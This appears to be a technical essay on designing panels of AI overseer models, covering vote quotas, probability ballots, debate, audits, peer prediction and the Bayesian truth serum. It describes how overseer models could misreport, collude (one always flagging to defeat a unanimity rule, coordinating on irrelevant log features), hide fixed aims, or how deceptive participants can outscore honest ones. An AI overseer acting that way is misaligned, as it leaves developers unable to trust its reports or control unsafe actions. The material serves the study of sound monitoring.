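Overseers with a common interest do best to report their signals when the quota is the best one for the evidence. To find that quota, let $h$ be the share of unsafe actions in which an overseer sees a danger sign, and $f$ the share of safe actions in which it sees one. With $n$ equally accurate, independent overseers and $\gamma$ defined as before (the expected loss from misses divided by that from false alarms), the panel should block when the number of flags exceeds

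$$\frac{n\ln\frac{1-f}{1-h}-\ln\gamma}{\ln\frac{h(1-f)}{f(1-h)}}.$$

For eleven overseers with $h=90\%$, $f=40\%$ and $\gamma=1$, this equals 7.57, so the quota is eight.

The developer needs labelled cases to measure $h$ and $f$. The measurements can be wrong because an overseer on a panel may distort its reports, and one working alone may sincerely clear every action because unsafe ones are rare. It is safer to test each overseer alone and ask it whether the record contains a danger sign, rather than whether to block the action. The developer has to estimate the share of unsafe actions from a random sample of real cases, because test sets usually contain a higher share than ordinary use does.

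A rough estimate of $f$ is often enough, as it is for the share of unsafe actions. If $h$ is 90%, a quota of eight is best for any $f$ between 30% and 48%.

The overseers' decision threshold also doesn't have to match the developer's exactly. In this panel, the probability of danger is 18% with seven danger signs and 75% with eight, so a developer with a 20% threshold and overseers with a 50% threshold both want a quota of eight. Kattwinkel and Winter (2026) prove in *Optimal Decision Mechanisms for Committees* that when strategic members all have the same threshold as each other, a designer can get its ideal decisions from them if and only if it wants the same quota as they do.

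The formula overstates the evidence when errors are correlated. A developer with enough labelled cases can instead measure how often actions with exactly five flags, six flags and so on are unsafe, and set the quota at the number of flags where that share passes the threshold. If the overseers are interchangeable and more flags always mean more danger, honest reporting is still an equilibrium, because a pivotal overseer can infer the total number of danger signs.

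### Reporting probabilities

A flag conveys the same message whether an overseer is slightly worried or nearly certain. A wider ballot asks each overseer for the probability $b_i$ that the action is unsafe, given the shared prior $\mu$ and its own evidence. The centre, a program that combines the reports, computes the panel's odds of danger as

$$\frac{\mu}{1-\mu}\prod_i\frac{b_i/(1-b_i)}{\mu/(1-\mu)}$$

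and blocks the action if they exceed $L_F/L_M$. Each factor in the product is one overseer's likelihood ratio, which it could also report directly.

Leaving out the division by the prior odds can make the combined estimate far too low. Suppose one action in ten is unsafe and three overseers with 70% accuracy all see danger signs, so each reports a 21% probability that the action is unsafe. The correct combined probability is 59%. Averaging the reports gives 21%, and multiplying their odds without dividing by the prior odds gives 1.7%, because that counts the rarity of danger three times.

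If the overseers share the threshold that the centre applies, honest reports produce the best possible decision given all the evidence. No single overseer can then gain by misreporting, as under any optimal rule, and here no group can either. The panel also makes fewer mistakes than it would by majority vote. If suspicion scores follow normal distributions that make a lone overseer right 70% of the time, eleven overseers are wrong in 4.1% of cases when they report probabilities and in 7.8% when they take a majority vote.

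The argument fails if the centre combines the reports wrongly. If the three overseers in the example had all noticed the same line in a log, they would have only one danger sign between them. The right answer would be 21%, but the formula would still give 59%. Overseers who knew this would have a reason to understate their suspicion. One remedy is to treat such shared evidence as part of the prior, as the jury model does.

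Wrong accuracy estimates do similar damage. In a panel of three, an overseer that is right 70% of the time but reports as though it were right 90% of the time outweighs two honest colleagues who disagree with it. It then decides every case, so the panel is right 70% of the time instead of 78%. Its colleagues could restore the balance by exaggerating too. But if overseers have different thresholds, each keeps exaggerating more to offset the others, as in the earlier example from Li, Rosen and Suen.

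A probability ballot also gives a faulty or hostile overseer more power than a vote does, since a report of 0% or 100% overrides everyone else. Capping likelihood ratios limits this power, but it also understates some of the strong evidence that honest overseers report.

### Straw polls and discussion

Overseers can also pool their evidence themselves, for example through a straw poll whose totals they all see before the binding vote. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) showed that when jurors can communicate, honest voting is an equilibrium under fairly general conditions, and that unanimity then causes fewer errors than any other rule. In the earlier example, where all twelve panel members must approve, a straw poll would reveal the number of danger signs, and everyone would then vote the same way. The average error would fall from 34% to 7.8%.

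Honesty in the straw poll depends mainly on agreement. *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty and Voting Rules* (Austen-Smith and Feddersen, 2005) explains Coughlan's result that jurors can be honest in the poll if they would all favour the same verdict whatever the pooled evidence showed. If their thresholds differ and everyone knows it, they can't share everything honestly under any voting rule. *Consistency and Communication in Committees* (Deimen, Ketelaar and Le Quement, 2013) notes that even a tiny chance of disagreement after sharing breaks the honest equilibrium.

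Coughlan obtained a similar result for mistrials, which occur when a jury agrees on neither verdict. The equivalent for a panel is to send every split decision to a human reviewer. An overseer's report then matters both when the others all approve and when they all flag. When an overseer in the panel of twelve sees a danger sign, the others are 7/3 times as likely to all flag as to all approve, so it does better to flag. But twelve overseers with 70% accuracy would send 98.6% of cases to review, and even with 99% accuracy they would send 11%.

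Austen-Smith and Feddersen ask what happens when members don't know each other's thresholds. In an oversight version of their example, three overseers hold a straw poll. A cautious overseer wants to approve an action only if all three see safe signs, while a lenient overseer wants to approve it if at least one of them does. One of the three is lenient and has seen a danger sign.

If all three must approve, its trial vote matters only when both colleagues saw safe signs and at least one is cautious. A false report of safety then wins the approval it wants. Lying carries no risk, because if the poll reveals more danger than it expected, it can still block the action in the binding vote. Under majority rule it has no such veto. If both colleagues are lenient and saw danger signs, its lie persuades them to approve an action that all three would want to block. Let $q$ be the probability that a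 colleague is cautious and $p$ the accuracy of the signals. The lenient overseer is honest if

$$\left(\frac{1-q}{q}\right)^2\ge\frac{p(1-p)}{p^3+(1-p)^3},$$

and a cautious overseer faces the mirror-image condition. At 70% accuracy, both types are honest if $q$ is between 43% and 57%. At 90% accuracy the range widens to between 26% and 74%.

Austen-Smith and Feddersen prove that fully honest discussion is an equilibrium under unanimity only if members are certain to agree once they have shared their evidence. Uncertainty about thresholds can therefore help under majority rule but not under unanimity. They conclude that a group should not require members to declare their biases before a discussion. Deimen and colleagues report that others have found that the benefit can disappear when members speak in turn, and that honesty in large committees is compatible with only slight disagreement.

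Their own remedy is to allow more than two possible reports. Suppose three overseers each report signs of data theft, signs of sabotage or neither, then decide by majority vote whether to block an action. Two lenient overseers want to block only if all three report the same kind of danger, while a strict one wants to block if all three report any danger. The strict overseer has seen signs of theft. If both colleagues saw sabotage, falsely reporting sabotage would get the action blocked, as it wants. If both saw theft, the same lie would let the action through. Its own evidence makes the second case more likely, so it reports truthfully. If the overseers could report only "danger" or "safe", Coughlan's impossibility result would apply again.

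Discussion also makes the choice of quota less important. *Deliberative Voting* (Gerardi and Yariv, 2006) allows any form of communication before the vote and proves that all rules short of unanimity then have the same set of possible equilibrium outcomes. Members can agree on a decision during the discussion and all vote for it, so no single vote can change the result. Under unanimity a single member can still overturn the agreement, which leaves a smaller set of outcomes. A developer can't use the theorem to predict which outcome a panel will reach, and some may be poor.

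Even sincere overseers can mislead each other if they share evidence selectively. *You All Need to Hear This* (Bauer and Haret, 2026) models a group in which members who disagree with the majority disclose only the evidence that supports their own view. In one example, five of nine facts favour the right answer, and two of three members start out believing it. The third reveals two facts that favour the wrong answer, and all three end up believing the wrong answer. Very large groups can recover, because nearly all the evidence eventually becomes public. In a small panel, the developer could require every overseer to list the evidence on both sides.

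### Debate between language models

Experiments with language models are less favourable to discussion. Choi and colleagues compared debate with a simple majority vote on seven benchmarks. In a debate, five copies of a model answered a question, read other copies' answers and revised their own over several rounds. The table shows average accuracy.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
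| One model alone | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Majority vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Best debate format | 73.8% | 69.9% |

Longer debates generally did no better. Choi and colleagues explain the result with a model in which each agent treats its peers' answers as new evidence. They prove that in this model, debate doesn't change an agent's belief in the right answer on average, so nearly all the gain comes from voting. Debate did slightly better than voting on the benchmark closest to oversight, which tests agreement with human preferences between chatbot replies, but accuracy there was only about 50%.

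These findings are consistent with Coughlan's. A straw poll helps because jurors know different things, but the copies all read the same question and so had no private evidence to pool. Debate should help a panel more if its members read different parts of a record. Since models may also follow a majority under pressure, a developer could collect sealed first reports before discussion begins.

### Two-round voting

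*The Art of Two-Round Voting* extends the straw poll to panels in which some members want one outcome regardless of the evidence. The procedure has five steps:

1. Every overseer receives its private evidence.
2. All overseers cast a first vote at the same time.
3. They see how many flags there were.
4. They vote again.
5. The majority in the second vote decides.

Overseers who follow the evidence report their signals in the first round. In the second, they flag if the combined evidence makes danger more likely than not. Their cutoff is the quota formula's value for these overseers alone, plus the number of overseers who always flag.

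This behaviour is guaranteed to lead a large panel to the decision its majority would want if it knew the truth. No group can gain more than a small amount by departing from it, and that amount shrinks to zero as the panel grows. The result avoids Coughlan's impossibility because it allows this small gain. The overseers must know how accurate the signals are and how many members have fixed preferences, and neither fixed camp may be a majority.

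Small panels benefit much less from it. Suppose that five of twenty overseers always flag, six always clear and nine follow the evidence. Suppose also that 60% of actions are unsafe, and that danger signs appear in 80% of unsafe actions and 60% of safe ones. The nine should flag in the second round if the first produced at least eleven flags. With that strategy, the panel is right 76% of the time. With ten times as many overseers of each kind, it would be right about 98% of the time.

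*The Art of Two-Round Voting* also tests the procedure on language models, this time with private evidence. Forty copies of a model voted on hiring a candidate. Five always favored hiring, three always opposed it, and 32 followed the evidence. A qualified candidate had an 80% chance of making a good impression, and an unqualified one had a 60% chance. When DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, was given these figures, one vote produced the right decision in 56% of 50 trials and two rounds did so in 88%. Perfect use of the evidence would give about 90%. GPT-4o, which does not reason at length before answering, did not benefit from the second round, scoring 50% with one round and 48% with two.

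### Asking overseers to predict the panel

Setting a quota requires the developer to know how often overseers raise false alarms. Schoenebeck and Tao (2021), in *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting*, designed a procedure that gets this information from the voters. Applied to a panel, it has six steps:

1. Each overseer states whether it wants to block regardless of the evidence, wants to clear regardless, or has become more or less inclined to block after seeing its own evidence.
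2. The centre counts "block regardless" and "more inclined" as danger reports and the other two answers as safe reports.
3. Each overseer that follows the evidence predicts the share of danger reports. The centre enters 0% for those who always want to block and 100% for those who always want to clear.
4. The centre finds the median prediction.
5. If more than half the panel wants the same outcome regardless of the evidence, that outcome wins.
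6. Otherwise, the panel blocks the action if the actual share of danger reports exceeds the median prediction.

Suppose eleven overseers all follow the evidence, half of all actions are unsafe, and each overseer sees a danger sign in 90% of unsafe actions and 60% of safe ones. An overseer that sees a danger sign expects 78% of its colleagues to see one too, and an overseer that sees a safe sign expects 66% of its colleagues to see a danger sign. Both predictions lie between 60% and 90%, so in a large panel the share of danger reports is above both when the action is unsafe and below both when it is safe. With eleven overseers, the procedure blocks an action when nine or more report danger, which is also the best quota. It is right 90% of the time, compared with 62% for a majority vote with informative reports.

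Asking an overseer whether it has become "more inclined" to block also avoids wasting evidence when danger is rare, because the overseer can truthfully report that its suspicion has risen even though it would still clear the action.

Schoenebeck and Tao prove that honesty is an approximate equilibrium even against coalitions and that the chance of a wrong decision falls exponentially as the panel grows. But for the signals in this example, their formula guarantees 99% reliability only with about 6,600 overseers. The proof assumes that overseers know the signals' accuracy and the share of each type, and Schoenebeck and Tao show that no procedure can offer such a guarantee if the shares are unknown. The proof also excludes overseers that want the wrong decision in both states.

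An AI overseer with a fixed aim might hide it for fear that the developer would replace it, but hiding it would not give the overseer more influence. It could pose as an evidence-follower, report safety and predict 100%, but the centre already enters those values for an overseer that admits it always wants to clear.

### Blocking when everyone approves

If all the overseers are more lenient than the developer, a strict quota can make matters worse. Kattwinkel and Winter's solution resembles a rule in the Talmud, under which a court acquitted a defendant in a capital case if the judges unanimously found the defendant guilty. In oversight, it works as follows:

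1. The developer estimates the prior, the overseers' accuracy and their shared threshold.
2. It calculates a lower and an upper limit on the number of clearances and commits to them publicly.
3. Each overseer flags or clears without seeing the other reports.
4. The action goes ahead only if the number of clearances lies within the limits. At a limit itself, the rule may require a random choice.

In an example based on theirs, nine overseers are each right two times in three, and safe and unsafe actions are equally common. The developer considers blocking a safe action as bad as approving an unsafe one, so it wants to approve an action if at least five overseers see signs that it is safe. The overseers consider blocking a safe action 16 times as bad as approving an unsafe one, so they would approve it if at least three of them see such signs.

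| Actions go ahead if | Unsafe actions that pass | Safe actions blocked | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five or more clear, honest reports (not an equilibrium) | 14% | 14% | 86% |
| Five or more clear, shared equilibrium | 93% | 0.4% | 53% |
| Three or more clear, honest reports | 62% | 0.8% | 68% |
| Four to eight clear, honest reports | 35% | 6.8% | 79% |

Under the last rule, an overseer that sees a danger sign can change the outcome in two cases by falsely clearing the action. If three colleagues clear it, the lie gets the action approved, as the overseer wants. If all eight clear it, the lie brings the total to nine and blocks an action the overseer is almost sure is safe. The expected loss from the second case slightly outweighs the expected gain from the first, so the overseer reports honestly. Kattwinkel and Winter prove that a rule of this form is the best possible mechanism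 for the developer, even among mechanisms that include discussion. Here the optimal rule adds a random choice at four clearances and is only 0.2 percentage points more accurate than the last rule.

The developer must be willing to block an action that all nine overseers call safe, even though the odds that it is safe are then 512 to 1. If overseers expect the developer to relent, they have no reason to be honest. They can also defeat the rule by agreeing that one of them will always flag. The vote to clear is then never unanimous, so the others can clear actions despite seeing danger signs without triggering the block. Near-identical models would often agree for innocent reasons, so the rule would block many safe actions. If the overseers are stricter than the developer, the same logic can require the developer to allow an action that every overseer flags.

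## Scoring each report, by audit or against other reports

A well-chosen quota or ballot gives overseers a reason to report honestly only if the developer has judged their aims correctly. A developer can also reward each report separately. If someone can establish the truth about a case, the reward can depend on whether the report was right. Otherwise, it has to depend on how the report relates to other overseers' reports.

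### Auditing a random sample

In an audit, the developer finds out after the vote whether an action really was unsafe, for instance by having engineers trace everything it changed. Doing this for every action would cost too much, but a random sample is enough to create an incentive. Suppose each overseer reports a probability $p$ that the action is unsafe. The developer then audits some of the cases and pays $1-(p-r)^2$ for each, where $r$ is 1 for an unsafe action and 0 for a safe one. This is the quadratic form of a proper scoring rule. An overseer that puts the probability at $b$ expects to fall short of the full payment by

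$$b(1-p)^2+(1-b)p^2=(p-b)^2+b(1-b).$$

The last term comes from the overseer's own uncertainty, and no report can change it. The term $(p-b)^2$ is zero only when $p=b$, so the overseer does best by reporting its belief. A report that is off by ten percentage points adds only 0.01 to the expected penalty, while one that is off by fifty points adds 0.25.

If overseers can only flag or clear, the developer can deduct $L_M$ for a miss and $L_F$ for a false alarm. An overseer that cares only about its score then flags whenever the probability of danger exceeds the developer's own threshold.

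Asking for probabilities also preserves evidence when danger is rare, but the quadratic rule gives overseers little reason to be careful. If one action in a thousand is unsafe, a danger sign from a 70% accurate overseer raises the probability from 0.1% to 0.23%. An overseer that ignores the sign and reports 0.1% loses about 0.000002 points on average. Under the logarithmic rule, which scores a report by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened, the same omission loses 0.0006 points. The two rules differ much less in how they treat errors near 50%. However, the logarithmic rule gives a report of 0% on an unsafe action a score of negative infinity, so the developer would have to limit how extreme a report can be.

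If the chance of an audit depends on the report, the developer has to correct for it. If engineers check only flagged actions, they catch false alarms but never misses, which teaches overseers to clear actions. A developer who audits 50% of flagged actions and 5% of cleared ones can multiply the scores for flagged actions by 2 and those for cleared actions by 20, which gives the same score on average as a full audit. Sampling real cases after the reports are in has another advantage over planting test cases, because overseers can't recognise which cases will count.

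Auditors make mistakes too. If an overseer is 70% sure of danger and knows that the auditor is wrong one time in ten, its best report is 66%, the chance that the auditor will find danger. That distortion is mild, but if the same false explanation fools both overseers and auditors, the scores will train overseers to believe it.

### How much individual reward is enough

Training a model on the panel's decision can teach it to shade its reports, and adding some reward for its own accuracy counteracts this. In the panel of three that raises many false alarms, the gradient for flagging on a danger sign is +0.125 under the individual reward and −0.0075 under the panel reward, with the two losses scaled to add up to 1. If the individual reward makes up a share $w$ of the total, training favours the honest flag when

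$$0.125\,w>0.0075\,(1-w),$$

which holds when $w$ is above about 6%. Both rewards require the truth about a case, so the same audits can supply them, and the 6% does not depend on how many cases the developer audits.

Other panels need a larger share. Eleven such overseers deciding by simple majority need about 14%. In the panel of twelve that must approve unanimously, about 12% removes the incentive to shade throughout training, even when that incentive is strongest. The panel of eleven whose members seldom notice a flaw needs about a third, because an overseer there that notices nothing still puts the probability of danger at 42%, which makes the individual reward for clearing small.

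The individual reward improves the panel's decisions only when the developer uses the honest reports to correct the quota. Under a simple majority, the panel of three is slightly more accurate when one overseer always clears than when all three report honestly.

### Overseers that care about the outcome

An overseer that wants an action to go ahead weighs its score against its chance of changing the decision. Let $a$ be the audit rate, $\Delta$ the score it expects to lose by misreporting an audited case, $V$ the value it places on the outcome and $\pi$ the probability that its vote is pivotal. It reports honestly if

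$$a\,\Delta>V\,\pi.$$

Suppose a correct report on an audited case earns $R$ and a wrong one earns nothing. On such a case, an overseer that is 70% sure of danger loses $0.4R$ on average by clearing it. If the developer audits 5% of cases and the overseer is on a panel of eleven that decides by majority, its vote decides the outcome about 10% of the time, and $R$ must exceed about $5V$ to deter a false report. For an overseer that is only 55% sure, $R$ must exceed about $21V$, because a false report then reduces its expected reward only slightly. To deter a bloc of three, which is decisive 44% of the time, $R$ must be about $22V$ even when all three members are 70% sure.

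A developer seldom knows $V$, but can choose how large a conflict of interest to guard against. In *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) show that multiplying every score by a large enough constant makes the scores outweigh any outside gain up to a limit the designer sets. They add that larger scores may lead reviewers to put in more effort than the task is worth.

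If overseers report probabilities, larger scores reduce distortion but don't eliminate it. Suppose that lowering a report by one percentage point raises the action's chance of going ahead by half a point, and that the developer audits 5% of cases. The overseer then does best to understate the danger by 25 points if the quadratic score is worth $20V$, and by 2.5 points if it is worth $200V$. The gain is proportional to the distortion but the penalty is proportional to its square, so a small enough distortion always benefits the overseer. If the overseer can choose between only two reports, a large enough penalty makes honesty strictly better unless its probability estimate is almost exactly at its threshold.

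### Peer prediction

In many oversight cases, nobody can establish the truth in time, or at all. The obvious substitute is to reward overseers for agreeing with each other, but this can suppress correct reports that are unusual. It did so in the earlier panel whose members notice a dangerous flaw in 30% of flawed actions and mistakenly see one in 5% of the rest.

Miller and co-authors' method, called *peer prediction*, rewards a report for what it implies about a colleague's report. In the flaw panel, it works as follows:

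1. The overseer reports whether it noticed a flaw.
2. The centre works out how likely a colleague is to report a flaw, given this report. The probability is 26% if the overseer reported a flaw and 16% if it did not.
3. The centre scores that probability against the colleague's actual report, using a proper scoring rule.

An overseer that has noticed a flaw believes the 26% figure. Under the quadratic rule, it expects a loss of 0.194 if it reports the flaw and 0.206 if it hides it, so reporting it is the better choice as long as the colleague is honest too. The overseer doesn't need to calculate anything if it trusts the centre to do so correctly.

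Scoring overseers against a colleague's report gives a much weaker incentive than an audit, because the colleague's report is an unreliable substitute for the truth. If overseers see a danger sign in a share $h$ of unsafe actions and $f$ of safe ones, a change in the probability of danger changes the predicted report by only $h-f$ times as much. The quadratic penalty is therefore multiplied by $(h-f)^2$. In the flaw panel this is $0.25^2$, or one-sixteenth, so auditing one case in sixteen gives overseers as strong an incentive as scoring every case against a colleague. For overseers with 70% accuracy, the equivalent audit rate is 16%.

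Peer prediction also requires the overseers and the centre to share a prior, and the centre to know how accurate the overseers are. Different signs must lead to different predictions about the colleague, a condition that Miller and colleagues call *stochastic relevance*. Miller and colleagues prove that this condition nearly always holds when the raters' signals depend on the same unknown quality. A designer can still remove the link between evidence and score by accident. *Theorist Toolbox* (Koren, 2026) describes an automated reviewer that rejected a scheme for eliciting honest grades because the scheme's score was independent of the grader's own evidence.

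The assumption of shared knowledge is most likely to fail where oversight matters most. Suppose an overseer finds a flaw so well hidden that the overseer expects a colleague to find it only 5% of the time. The centre's prediction is 16% after a report of "no flaw" and 26% after an honest report. Because 16% is closer to 5%, the overseer expects a better score from hiding the flaw. Miller and colleagues describe the same incentive for reviewers who know something about a colleague's tastes that the centre does not. They propose asking about each kind of information separately. Here, the developer could ask both whether there is a flaw and how easy it would be to miss.

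### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004 Drazen Prelec published a method that does not require the centre to know the prior. The *Bayesian truth serum* rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted. It has four steps:

1. Each overseer gives an answer and predicts what share of the panel will give each answer.
2. For each answer $k$, the centre calculates the actual share $\bar x_k$ and the geometric mean of the predictions, $\bar y_k$.
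3. An overseer that gave answer $k$ receives an information score of $\ln(\bar x_k/\bar y_k)$.
4. It also receives a prediction score of $\sum_k \bar x_k\ln(y_k/\bar x_k)$, where $y_k$ is its own prediction. This is zero if the prediction is exactly right and negative otherwise.

In a very large version of the flaw panel, 30% of overseers report a flaw when there is one. Those who noticed it predict that 26% will report a flaw, and the others predict 16%, so the geometric mean of the predictions is 18%. "Flaw" is therefore surprisingly common, meaning more common than predicted. When there is no flaw, 5% report one and the geometric mean is 16%, so "flaw" is surprisingly rare. The table gives the information scores.

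| Answer | Score if there is a flaw | Score if there is none | Expected score after noticing a flaw | Expected score after noticing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw | +0.50 | −1.16 | +0.26 | −0.46 |
| No flaw | −0.15 | +0.13 | −0.11 | +0.01 |

Honesty has the higher expected score after either sign, although most of the panel misses the flaw.

The overseers must still share a prior, and the guarantee applies only to large groups. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) point out in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* that the required group size depends on the prior and that nobody can calculate it in practice. A panel of three or eleven may well be too small.

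### Equilibria that carry no information

Honesty is an equilibrium under these methods, but it is never the only one. Under peer prediction, if every overseer in the flaw panel always reports "no flaw", no single overseer gains by reporting differently. Always reporting "no flaw" also gives a lower loss than honesty, at 0.024 per report compared with an average of 0.143.

Miller and colleagues suggest subtracting another rater's score from each rater's own, so that the whole group cannot gain at once. They also suggest randomly choosing which rater each report is scored against after the reports are in, and bringing in an outside expert when the pattern of reports looks suspicious. The subtraction removes the group's gain from silence, but silence remains an equilibrium.

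The truth serum gives every overseer a score of zero when they all give and predict the same answer. If its two parts are weighted equally, the scores always add up to zero, so overseers can't raise their total by coordinating. But Mytsyk and colleagues note that the information score is the same if every overseer reports the opposite of what it believes. They argue that training is unlikely to produce this outcome, because a model that starts out mostly honest would first have to pass through mixtures of honest and reversed reports that score lower.

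*Correlated agreement* compares reports across several cases. An overseer gains a point when its report matches another overseer's on the same case and loses a point when it matches that overseer's report on a different case. Overseers that clear every case match in both comparisons, so they earn zero. Honest overseers in the flaw panel earn 0.03 on average.

Overseers would score far higher by coordinating on something irrelevant. If they all flagged actions whose log had an even number of lines, they would always agree on the same case and agree half the time on different ones, for an average score of 0.5, sixteen times the honest score. People would have to arrange such a scheme, but models trained on similar data may already respond to the same irrelevant features, and this reward could strengthen that tendency.

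### Scores that feed into a bonus or cutoff

All these guarantees apply to the average score. They may fail if the developer turns scores into something else, such as a bonus for overseers whose scores pass a cutoff. Suppose an overseer believes an action is 70% likely to be unsafe and earns a bonus only if its squared error is below 0.05. An honest report of 70% never earns the bonus, because its squared error is 0.09 if the action is unsafe and 0.49 if it is safe. A report of 90% earns the bonus if the action is unsafe, which gives the overseer a 70% chance by its own estimate.

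Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, looked for scoring methods in which honesty is at least as likely as any other strategy to pass a cutoff, wherever the cutoff is set. They found that no existing peer prediction method has this property without strong assumptions. A lottery has it if the centre converts each score into a probability of winning a fixed prize. With a quadratic score, the overseer in the example has a 79% chance of winning if it reports 70% and a 75% chance if it reports 90%. Any overseer that wants the prize therefore reports honestly, however it values points.

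Lotteries add noise, which makes it harder to tell careful overseers from careless ones. Zhang and colleagues reduce the noise by dividing the cases into groups, holding a lottery for each and averaging the results. For reports with two possible values, they propose *enforced agreement*, which fixes in advance how often each report may appear. If an overseer clears too many cases, the centre changes the excess, chosen at random, to flags before it counts agreements with a colleague, so an overseer gains nothing by clearing everything. The method works whenever two overseers' signals are positively correlated. In most of the paper's tests with two-valued signals, it distinguished levels of effort better than the alternatives.

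Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average score, so the original guarantees apply. A developer introduces a cutoff by deploying only the models that pass a test, or by training on only the best and worst answers.

### Peer prediction with language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted peer prediction to written answers. Several *participants* answer a question, and one or more *experts*, which can be much weaker models, estimate how likely each answer is. An answer earns a high score if reading it helps the experts predict the other participants' answers. If $A_s$ is the answer being scored, $A_t$ another participant's answer and $P_j$ the probability that expert $j$ assigns, the score is

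$$S_s=\sum_t\sum_j\bigl[\log P_j(A_t\mid A_s)-\log P_j(A_t)\bigr].$$

The experts can earn scores as well, for giving high probabilities to the answers that participants actually wrote. The experiments did not use this feature.

Qiu and co-authors prove two theorems. If all participants and experts share a prior, honest answers and honest probabilities form an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher expected payoff. If their priors differ but come from the same population and don't vary without limit, honesty is still approximately an equilibrium when there are enough participants and experts. The number needed is

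$$\frac{16c}{g}\ln\left(\frac{c}{g}+\frac{k}{d}\right).$$

Here $c$ is the sum of a limit on how informative one answer can be about another and a limit on how far priors differ, $g$ is the largest possible gain from lying, $k$ is the number of possible answers, and $d$ is the chance that the guarantee fails. If $c$ is 1, two answers are possible, and the developer accepts a gain of 0.1 and a failure rate of 5%, the formula requires more than 600 participants and the same number of experts. The main experiment had four participants and one expert, so the guarantee can't be used to support its results.

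That experiment used 37,079 questions from 85 fields, including mathematics, medicine and law. The researchers first trained a model with eight billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then scored answers from four copies of the original model, one of which was instructed to deceive, and trained the damaged model to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones. Training on 120,000 pairs of these answers restored most of the lost accuracy. The expert had only 135 million parameters, but training on its scores worked better than training on direct quality ratings from a judge with seven billion.

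In separate tests, Qiu and colleagues measured how well scores distinguished honest from deceptive answers. Ordinary judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when participants were more than 100 times the expert's size. Peer prediction tended to work better as the size gap widened, and they suggest this is because a strong expert can predict the answers by itself, so another participant's answer adds little. A weak expert depends on that answer, so it matters more whether the answer is helpful or misleading.

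Weak experts did not always have the advantage. When participants were honest and deceptive versions of one model, the honest version scored higher on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the pair of models, and the highest figure came from an expert almost five times the participants' size. The wrong expert can also favor incorrect answers. Scores had a correlation of 0.19 with correctness when the expert had half a billion parameters, but −0.16 when it had seven billion. An ordinary judge with seven billion parameters reached 0.24. Qiu and colleagues recommend testing candidate experts on tasks with known answers, so a developer would still need some audits.

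Qiu and colleagues state that they do not consider collusion, so their theorems cover only participants that deceive on their own. In their tests with four participants and a seven-billion-parameter expert, deceptive participants scored higher than honest ones once they made up half the group. With a much smaller expert, honest participants still scored higher at two against two, but results were mixed when three of the four deceived. A bloc of overseers could exploit this weakness.

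The participants also usually wrote 300 to 1,000 words of reasoning, which gives an expert far more to work with than a flag from a typical panel vote. Oversight panels that want to use this method would need written reports.

### The truth serum as reward and as voting rule

Mytsyk and colleagues used the truth serum to train models against *sycophancy*, the habit of adapting answers to a user's opinion. A three-billion-parameter model received true-or-false questions, each with a user's stated view, and produced 64 responses to each question. Each response contained an answer and a prediction of how people would answer. The 64 responses served as the panel, and each response's truth-serum score was its reward, so the training used no correct answers.

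On 100 test questions, the share of answers that changed when the user expressed an opinion fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy under that pressure rose from 80% to 93%. With training on correct answers instead, the share was 5%. Unlike a majority-vote reward, the truth serum gives a unanimous group no reward, so it does not strengthen a shared error. It does not correct one either, because training cannot favor one answer over another when all receive the same reward.

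The results supported parts of the theory. When the researchers removed the prediction score, the model collapsed onto a single answer, as they had expected. But rewarding the predictions alone reduced sycophancy almost as much as the full score, which their analysis can't explain. A variant with a stronger guarantee for small groups did not reduce sycophancy, while a simpler one with weaker guarantees, which gives a higher reward for agreement on a rare answer, did about as well as the original. Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture that this higher reward for rare answers is what reduces sycophancy. With four other models, the reduction was not statistically significant under the ordinary instructions. The researchers trained each configuration only once.

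Liu's 2026 workshop paper, *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, tested the truth serum as a way to combine answers. Four language models judged 871 code-review items, and every variant of the method was about one percentage point less accurate than a plain majority vote. The variants' probabilities were better calibrated, though, with 21% to 32% less calibration error. Liu also withdrew a claim that the team beats the best single reviewer, pending a harder test.

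Liu attributes the loss of accuracy to the method's assumptions, because language models are not strategic agents and their shared training data makes their errors depend on one another. The lack of strategy matters less when the score is a training reward, which can shape a model's reports without any strategic reasoning. Liu's models received no such reward, so the study doesn't test the truth serum's effect on honesty. Shared training data is a problem with or without such a reward, because models that agree only because they share an error can appear to have evidence for their answer.

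### Asking whether two reports share a source

Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, ask a judging model whether two responses describe the same source, instead of asking which is better. The score is the share of same-source pairs the model recognises, plus the share of mismatched pairs it rejects, minus 1. If it recognises 80% of same-source pairs and rejects 70% of mismatched ones, the score is 0.5, while guessing gives zero.

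For a panel, the pairs would be two overseers' written reports on the same action or on different actions. An overseer that leaves out or garbles what it saw makes its report harder to match, because altering a report without new evidence cannot increase the information it shares with another report. This is the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Robertson and Koyejo also prove that a developer can confirm high values of this measure from far fewer samples than the more familiar Shannon measure of shared information may require.

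They tested the method against attacks that altered responses to distort their scores. It still separated faithful from problematic content, scoring 0.70 to 0.77 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Judges that rated quality directly scored 0.54 to 0.67. Both methods can use the same underlying model, so a developer could switch from direct rating to this method without a stronger judge.

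Robertson and Koyejo warn that the guarantee can fail if agents add unhelpful overlap to their reports. If two overseers both copied an action's serial number into their reports, the reports would be easy to match even if neither overseer had examined the action. A developer could remove such details before comparing reports, but would have to know which ones to remove.
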